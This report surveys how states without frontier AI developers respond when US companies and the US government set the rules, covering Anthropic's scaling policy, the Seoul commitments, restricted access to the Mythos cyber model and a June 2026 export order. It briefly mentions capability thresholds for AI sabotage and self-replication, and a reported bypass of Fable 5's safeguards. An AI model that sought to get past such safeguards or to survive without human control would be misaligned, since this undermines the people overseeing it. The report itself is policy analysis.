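# How States Without Frontier AI Developers Respond When One Country or Company Sets the Standards

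## What it means for one actor to set frontier AI standards

The most capable general-purpose AI models come from a handful of companies, most of them American. These companies decide how to test a new model, when to call it safe enough, who may use it and for what purposes. The American government has begun to make some of these decisions itself. Hospitals, banks and ministries in other countries use the models on terms their own governments had no part in setting. Political scientists study this kind of situation as hegemony, a dominant state's power to win acceptance for its rules. With AI, however, the rules often start in a private company, and other states may first encounter them as features of a product.

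### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. Companies used nearly the same definition in the safety commitments they signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text archived by AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because the definition is relative, a country can lose its place at the frontier if its companies stop improving their models while others continue.

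A non-developer state is one with no company under its own control that builds frontier models, even if it has smaller AI firms. Britain is a non-developer state by this definition. DeepMind developed in Britain and still has its laboratory there, but Google bought it for around $500 million in 2014, according to Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. The Seoul text supports this classification because it defines a company's "home government" as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Google was the signatory, so the home government for DeepMind's models is the US government.

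France and Canada are different cases because each has a developer that signed at Seoul, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Signing committed a company to rules for frontier models but did not show that it had one, and *Capability club*, an early 2026 essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), places the middle powers as a group behind the frontier. If Mistral or Cohere caught up and remained domestically owned, its home country would no longer count as a state without a frontier developer.

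A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot set the rules alone. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, the policy writer Leicht suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. Many states without frontier AI developers are weaker than middle powers, and Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage.

Standards can be formal or de facto. A formal standard is a technical document that a recognised standards body has adopted under its voting rules. A de facto standard is a rule or practice that no shared body has adopted, but that others follow because of the position of the company or country that set it, here called the standard-setter. A government can send delegates to argue against a draft formal standard, but it has no such forum for objecting to a company's threshold for releasing a model.

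### The four decisions

A standard-setter first decides what to test. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is a useful example because it has published more than most about how it decides. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds of dangerous ability: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Cyberattack has no threshold of its own. Anthropic may still test for it, but nothing in the table of thresholds depends on the result. A finance ministry that worries mainly about the software in its banks might have chosen different thresholds.

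Under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, make the final decision about what counts as safe enough. If their case for going ahead rests largely on a comparison with the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreement but have no veto.

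Access is a separate decision, because a developer can offer the same model with stricter or looser safeguards. Since October 2024 Anthropic's policy has allowed different safeguards for the general public and for sufficiently trusted users, and the 2026 version allows trusted users to be exempt from some filters. Whoever chooses the trusted users therefore decides which countries' laboratories and security agencies get the model with looser safeguards.

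The last decision is which uses to permit. A developer lists forbidden uses and enforces the list by suspending accounts, filtering, or training the model to refuse.

### How a decision reaches another state

A developer's standards reach other countries most directly through its product. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to train its models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, and to run a classifier, a second model that flags harmful questions and answers. It used the classifier on its own website, in the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model, and at its distribution partners. A virologist in Jakarta gets the same refusal as one in Boston. No Indonesian official has approved that refusal, and none can switch it off unless the developer grants an exemption.

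Contract terms are the second route. Anthropic's 2023 policy required an acceptable-use policy that restricted at least catastrophic and high-harm uses, and the company kept the option of restricting access in cases of extreme misuse. The 2026 version makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for reviewing major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A rule written in San Francisco can therefore end up in an agreement with a foreign distributor. A large customer can try to negotiate these terms, unlike a refusal trained into the model.

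The developer's home government can also impose the decision. An older precedent is the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", since rescinded, which let only a favoured group of countries import large amounts of frontier chips. Leicht reads it as an attempt to build alliances by attaching conditions to exports. In June 2026 an American order applied to the models themselves and cut off foreign users. Middle powers control almost none of the frontier models. Leicht goes further and claims that they control none of the computing power, model weights (the trained parameters) or access to advanced systems that they need. That is too strong, since ECFR credits several of them with a notable presence in the AI supply chain.

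The Seoul commitments gave companies' home governments a privileged role even without a government order. Companies were to set their risk thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments, and to share with them details too sensitive to publish. For outside testing, the text lists independent evaluators, home governments, and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Under that wording, another country's testing institute has no standing of its own, though a company may still invite it to take part.

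The fourth route is through foreign law, when a legislature or regulator copies a practice that began with the standard-setter. Here the receiving state does choose whether to adopt the practice, but it may not control the options available to it. The history of Anthropic's policy shows how much a practice can change before it reaches that state.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 drew on public precedents. The company modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It took the policy's general design from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, and it acknowledged policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States. In a companion text, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's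 advocacy of the same idea.

If a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards. A model reached the third level if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would stop scaling up its models or delay their release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

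At Seoul, sixteen companies adopted the same structure, among them firms from France, Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had added further names by February 2025. The commitments kept thresholds set in advance and the hardest promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not bring the risk below its threshold. They dropped the numbered levels and specific tests, and left each company to choose its own thresholds and explain them in a framework published by the next summit in France. By then, one company's practice had become something like a de facto standard, with two governments as hosts but no shared body to enforce it.

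Twenty-seven states and the EU, but not China, aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit, the law firm Freshfields reported. With shared thresholds, companies would no longer have decided alone what is safe enough. In July 2026, Anthropic was still writing in its policy that countries "should attempt to harmonize" their governance.

California turned the published framework into a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. According to the legislature's digest, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters in *SB 53* (2025), the state added reports of critical safety incidents, confidential summaries of the risks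 from a company's internal use of its models, protection for whistleblowers, and civil penalties. The digest lists no duty to withhold a dangerous model. The legislature also removed an earlier draft's requirement for a yearly independent audit from 2030.

According to the digest, a large developer must describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This matters to states elsewhere because it lists the leading companies' practices alongside formal standards, and a practice included in such a description gains some legal status without a vote in any standards body.

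Many of these developers are based in California, so SB 53 by itself is not yet a case of foreign copying, although Newsom's signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a model for policy "beyond our borders". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a clearer example of the companies' standards spreading abroad. Anthropic says that its policy and others like it helped to inform the code and New York's RAISE Act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, goes further and describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. Anthropic has an obvious interest in claiming this influence, but the rules do clearly resemble the companies' policies. It is harder to tell how much the companies caused, because officials in Britain, the EU and the United States were already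 working on proposals when Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy, and the company drew on them.

Anthropic's policy has since changed more than the policies modelled on it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May 2025, still contained the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and described good risk governance as "exportable". In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to those recommendations alone. It still has a firm duty to delay when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably powerful model, or when it has strong evidence that all such competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In other situations it would "strongly consider"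 a pause.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others go on, the least careful set the pace. It adds that it often could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company cannot implement some of the higher safeguards alone. These are serious reasons, and a foreign government can do little about most of them. But the Seoul promise not to deploy contained no exception for what rivals do. The signatories did reserve the right to change their approaches if they explained why, and Anthropic has explained its changes.

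A state that copies a legal duty to publish a safety framework leaves the contents to the company, which can change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The February version made substantial changes, while most of the later edits were small. Under the policy, changes like February's need approval from Anthropic's board, in consultation with its trust, but not from any government.

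### Where the models and the computing power are

States would have less reason to follow anyone's thresholds if they could easily switch suppliers. ECFR reports that the United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 of the 86 cutting-edge models that came out in 2024, or about 85 per cent. The model count is two years old, and "cutting-edge" must be a broader category than "frontier", since there have never been 86 frontier models at once. Both figures also combine two rivals with very different policies on access.

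Private investment in AI in 2024 came to $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Microsoft, Google and Amazon account for nearly two-thirds of cloud computing revenue, and most countries depend almost entirely on American providers for their cloud services. The EU has set aside €20 billion for AI computing centres, while Stargate, a single American data-centre project, has a planned budget of $500 billion.

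### The responses open to a state

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, recommends four courses: specialise, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge. All of them are ways to gain more control over the technology. States can also go after the rules, which makes the full list longer:

- Object, on grounds of sovereignty, to a foreign company or government deciding for it.
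- Attach its own conditions to entry into its market.
- Take the matter to the United Nations, a summit or another international forum.
- Work on formal standards in the bodies where it has a vote.
- Join the leader's group and bargain for access from inside.
- Become hard to replace in one part of the supply chain.
- Build a national model, or pool money and computing power with other states.
- Run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's permission.
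- Buy from several countries, so that no single supplier can cut it off.
- Accept the terms as they come.

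## Anthropic's choice of who could use Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help engineers repair software, but it could also help criminals break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, gives this dual use as the main reason for withholding it.

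No published rule required Anthropic's decision about who could use Mythos. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low for the dangers that the policy does cover. Foreign governments therefore could not have learned from the policy who would get access to Mythos.

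Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in April that Mythos could carry out sophisticated attacks that would take human professionals days, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. In May, AISI said it could not yet tell whether the model was an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Until shortly before June, the institute was the only organisation outside the United States known to have access.

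### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and it promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

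Anthropic allowed its partners to use Claude Mythos only for defensive cybersecurity work. It chose them by its own criterion, whether they maintained important software infrastructure, though it worked closely with the Trump administration on the rollout.

JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named. Bank of America had also been in the programme from the start, and other American banks joined within weeks, according to *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Banks run a lot of old software and depend on each other's payments, so financial authorities in other countries were among the first to complain.

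### What other governments asked for

Finance ministers and regulators discussed Mythos at the International Monetary Fund's spring meeting in Washington in April. *India fintechs scramble for access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the BBC that the threat deserved every finance minister's attention. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was preparing to question them about their readiness. ECB supervisors were still gathering information about the model themselves.

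German officials asked for access outright. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, wanted every institution to have the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. His colleague Michael Theurer told Reuters that the European Commission and European governments should officially request access from Anthropic, "or rather the United States". People familiar with Anthropic's plans told Reuters in April that European banks would get access within days or weeks, once the company had checked that the rollout was secure.

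That did not happen on schedule, and euro area banks were still waiting for access on 19 May. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that Anthropic would instead brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, through its chair Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Supervisors could learn from a briefing which kinds of flaw to worry about, but not which flaws a particular bank's systems contained.

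Officials from Japan's three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo on 12 May to seek access to Mythos. The American side indicated that it would look favourably on their request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met Bessent the same day and then announced a working group of officials and companies on the cyber risk. The next day a source told Reuters that the banks would get access in about two weeks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). On 2 June Katayama said that the government and several financial institutions had been given access and that Japan was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). The banks evidently thought, as Theurer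 had in Germany, that an American minister could help them get a private company's product, though none of this proves that Bessent decided the matter.

India asked for more than anyone else. By mid-April, payment companies such as Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing Anthropic for early access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The National Payments Corporation of India, the country's payment authority, and a few banks also wanted access. India's central bank consulted the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. The government negotiated with Washington and Anthropic at the same time and asked for "equitable" access, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

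Indian officials also wanted Anthropic to host its models inside the country. According to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*, they argued that banks, telecoms and critical infrastructure could not rely on AI systems that run abroad. India's own data sovereignty rule also made it harder to accept the access it was seeking. Since 2018 its central bank has required payment firms to store their transaction data only on servers in India, but Mythos ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States. Manikandan and Gopakumar of Reuters reported in April that this could make tests on local data hard to arrange.

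### The extension of 2 June

Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June, bringing the total to roughly 200. They came from more than fifteen countries and worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The company had consulted its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, which was the only government it named.

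Anthropic did not publish a list of countries. A person familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times fourteen names:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Asia | India, Japan, South Korea |
| Other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | Australia, Canada, New Zealand |

The United States and Britain bring the total to sixteen, so the list may be close to complete. It contains no country in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia or the Gulf, and India is the only developing country on it. Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach much further.

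A country's presence on the list meant only that at least one organisation there had been chosen. South Korea's places went to companies including Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Belgium is home to Swift and Euroclear, which much of the world's financial system uses to send payment messages and settle trades. India's government had declined to lobby for individual companies and concentrated on critical infrastructure, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*. Anthropic's announcement did not mention hosting the model in India or anywhere else abroad.

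NATO also gained access, as did ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, though only in principle. Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for the model, and Anthropic told them the following weekend that ENISA could join. But Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, found that the two sides still had to agree on terms. The EU also had to set up its own secure arrangements for using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for the delay. The American order of June then interrupted the talks.

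ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5, by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AISI got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission now wants a standing procedure for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

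### OpenAI's wider circle

OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber models, but it gave more users access. By early June, a larger group of trusted partners had GPT-5.5, a model with similar abilities. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while the Commission's talks with Anthropic had still produced nothing, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber before Mythos 5 and has since received GPT-6 Astra.

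When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would expand access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI runs the programme and decides who qualifies, as Anthropic does with Glasswing. Still, a second supplier was useful to the EU, which could start learning about such models without waiting for Anthropic.

### Did the restriction protect everyone?

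Anthropic's case for the restriction was that it gave the people who maintain the most widely used software time to find and fix its flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Countries with no partner in the programme would benefit too, because a hospital in Nairobi that runs Windows or Linux receives the same fixes as one in Chicago, provided it installs its updates.

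By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but repairs were much slower. Only 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to software maintainers, about 6 per cent, had been patched by 22 May, according to WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos 1 access status*, a software vendor's account of Anthropic's update. The figure probably leaves out many of the repairs partners made to their own code, but Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them.

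For shared software, this argument supports Anthropic's choice. If maintainers could not keep up with the reports they already had, giving access to more users in more countries would mostly have added to the backlog. The argument is much weaker for software that only its owner can repair, such as a national payment system or a bank's forty-year-old ledger. American partners were not going to scan India's payment network, and a Microsoft update would not fix it. Owners of such systems who were left out missed most of the head start that the restriction was meant to give defenders.

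OpenAI had a comparable model within two months, so the head start was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. This left defenders outside both companies' programmes with less time to prepare and still without the best tools.

Critics object to Anthropic making this choice. The strategic paper *Claude Mythos: The Model Too Dangerous to Release* calls the restriction "international allocation without an international mandate". Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) says that excluded countries miss the early warning, the chance to test the model, and the time to prepare before the risks spread.

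Ranking software by how many people depend on it has an effect similar to ranking states, although Anthropic could answer that it only did the former. New Zealand has about five million people, so even the complete failure of its power grid would affect far fewer than 100 million people. An organisation there would qualify more easily through code that foreigners use than through its importance to New Zealand. The size of the potential damage also does not easily explain why several large American banks had access in April while euro area banks of comparable importance did not. Security checks may account for some of that gap, and familiarity with American firms and officials probably does too.

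The objection is less persuasive against the decision to withhold the model from general release. A general release would have given it to attackers as well, and countries with few security engineers would probably have suffered most. It is also hard to name a public body that could have taken over the selection in April. Some officials in the EU's AI Office thought it had too few staff and too little authority to handle a major crisis, according to a Politico report that IAPP cites. Even without such a body, Anthropic could have made the process fairer by consulting more than one government and reserving places for national payment systems, whatever the size of the country.

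Excluded authorities could still make their banks prepare. Canepa reported in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that on 7 July the ECB gave euro area banks until 31 October to submit plans for protecting exposed systems, fixing flaws faster and replacing old technology. Those banks still had no access to Mythos, by then partly because of the June order. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes that the ECB can demand tests and repairs but cannot supply the tool that finds the flaws. Also on 7 July, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that cyber disruptions could start runs on companies or countries that people see as less secure. If investors come to treat access to such models as a sign of security, exclusion could itself become a financial risk.

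Anthropic also sold Claude Security, which scans code with its public models, and offered the programme's search tools to trusted security teams on request. Singapore, which was not on the reported list, decided to rely on what it could get. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that capable models were already available for most uses and that the country would work with several providers. But it named cybersecurity as one of the few uses for which frontier access helps.

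Security teams can now apply for Anthropic's latest restricted model, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, so an organisation in Nairobi or Jakarta no longer has to wait for an invitation, though Anthropic still vets applicants. Access can also be withdrawn after it is granted. Ten days after Anthropic announced the June extension, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that these tools help defenders only if access is reliable and uninterrupted.

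## The American order that cut off foreign users in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models that share an underlying system. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, and the company switched them off for everyone, including Americans. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

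| Date | Event | What users outside the United States had |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5, on general release |
| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21 pm Washington time, and Anthropic disables both models that night | Neither model |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Neither model |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | Neither model yet |
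| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | Fable 5, with talks on Mythos 5 for foreign partners still going on |

Foreign governments had little reason to expect a compulsory order on 12 June. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit new models for safety testing 30 days before general release. Officials had reportedly cut this from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

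### The legal mechanism

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model to any country or give it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

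Export controls usually cover things that leave the country, but American rules also cover "deemed exports". When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. A "deemed re-export" is the equivalent abroad, such as when a German company gives controlled American technology to an Indian employee in Munich. Lutnick's letter included both, so Anthropic had to lock out its own foreign employees in San Francisco as well as its customers in Paris.

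It is doubtful whether the export regulations cover a service like Claude. Export-control experts told Reuters that companies do not generally export their AI models. A customer in Paris sends a question to a server and receives an answer, while the model stays on the server. The experts said the regulations do not control that kind of remote access. The Commerce Department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but complied within hours, so the order took effect before any court could consider whether the department had the authority to issue it.

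CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the department did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had to comply immediately and had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have prevented most ordinary exports but not deemed exports, because foreign nationals living in the United States would still have had access.

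Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that foreign employees can reach a restricted model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated agent that sends it requests. Anthropic would often be unable to tell who had started such a request. Individual licences were also impractical, because Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use the product.

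### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter. Bloomberg also saw a copy and reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it. That would also fit Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

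Anthropic later said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, other companies had also warned that people could get around the safeguards for malicious purposes.

The government had a serious argument for acting quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, which Anthropic said at launch it probably could not make perfect. An official who hears that someone has got past them, and does not yet know how far, has reason to stop access before investigating. Uljan Sharka, of the Italian AI company Domyn, told Politico that he did not blame Trump and that Anthropic had forced the administration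 to act by describing its models as so capable of finding flaws, The National reported.

Anthropic replied that the reported weakness was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other public models already had. At the time of the order, the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic objected to recalling a commercial product on those grounds and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases. It still wants officials to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

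Anthropic's position is supported by its later tests, in which it reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreign intelligence services did little to deny them this particular ability. Anthropic is an interested party, but it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

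A ban by nationality was also a strange way to address a weakness in safeguards, since an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration was acting on domestic cybersecurity concerns and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. His interpretation does little to account for the fear of foreign intelligence services that Lutnick cited in his letter, but it fits how the dispute ended, with changes to the safeguards and no change in who Anthropic's public customers were.

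Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration may also have contributed. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Trump has also called the company "radical left" and "woke" in a social media post. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, reportedly at the government's request, so hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the administration's new interest in who uses these models.

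### Who lost access abroad

Foreign users had Fable 5 for three days before they all lost access. Some businesses already depended on it, because some software switches automatically to a supplier's latest model. They could go back to Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available.

The EU's loss was limited because ENISA was still negotiating terms for Mythos and did not yet have a working tool. Chatham House writes that the EU lost access days after Anthropic had offered it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU was still seeking Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

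Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The order as reported made no exception for allied governments' testers, and Chatham House says such restrictions affect foreign AI safety institutes. It considers this bad for American security too, because fewer people can gather evidence about the models or prepare for a crisis that crosses borders, such as a financial crash. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, though the size of that effect is hard to judge after two weeks.

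It is less certain whether the order covered the earlier Mythos Preview, which some foreign organisations, such as Japan's largest banks, already had. Lutnick wrote of "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include it. Anthropic took the order to cover only its two newest models and said that its others were unaffected. On that reading, a bank in Tokyo could have kept scanning its software with Mythos Preview but could not have moved to Mythos 5. Anthropic did not name any foreign partner that lost access.

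### What foreign leaders asked for at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June, beginning three days after the order. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the different treatment of non-American users. Most of them were careful in public. European leaders lobbied for Europe to count as a trusted partner of the United States, and diplomats expected them to stay out of Trump's quarrel with Anthropic.

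President Emmanuel Macron, the host, was the most openly critical. He said the decision had "clarified the stakes" because one government could cut off access, according to Fortune (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, Japan Today reported. According to an Associated Press report carried by AM 590 The Answer, he wanted the security agencies of democratic countries to cooperate directly. He promised more money for French AI in case that cooperation failed.

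Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made her request more gently. She said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, since their financial systems were interconnected. This is a strong argument, because an attack on a European bank can spread to the American banks that trade with it. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies introduce powerful models responsibly.

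German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the American government and said the technology should be available to all countries. He added that Europe needed to catch up.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters in Ireland on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). In a speech in Dublin he said that sovereignty requires unhindered access to AI. A country can have such access without building a frontier model, but only if it has several suppliers or one it can trust. Carney tried for both, as Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the large AI companies, and at Evian it supported a proposal for an American-led coalition.

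Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, made the broadest case. He called cyberspace a global public good and said that no country could be truly secure there unless all countries were. But in the speech published by PMIndia, he asked for access to frontier models only for "democratic nations", so that they could protect their critical systems. That would include India but leave out many countries of the Global South, though he said the Global South should share in the benefits of AI. Modi also wanted common standards and testing frameworks, and cited civil aviation and shipping as industries where countries had agreed on global rules.

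Japan and South Korea were much quieter. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) places both Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and President Lee Jae-myung at Evian, but the Reuters and Associated Press reports that give the views of Macron, von der Leyen and Carney do not quote either of them on the order. Both countries had reason to avoid a public dispute. Japanese banks had sought Mythos through the US Treasury a month earlier, and Samsung and SK Hynix had just received places in Glasswing. Leicht argues that Japan and South Korea need American security guarantees and so would be unreliable members of any rival AI project. That need may also explain their silence, though their diplomats could have complained in private.

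After the controls had ended, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should take part in the process, so that countries apply similar controls instead of having controls imposed on them. He was asking for a say in the rules as well as access to the models.

At a closed lunch on 17 June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards. He also told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine". All three American companies sell to foreign governments and had a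 commercial interest in calming them. Altman's forum would still have given other states a role in setting tests, which the June order had not.

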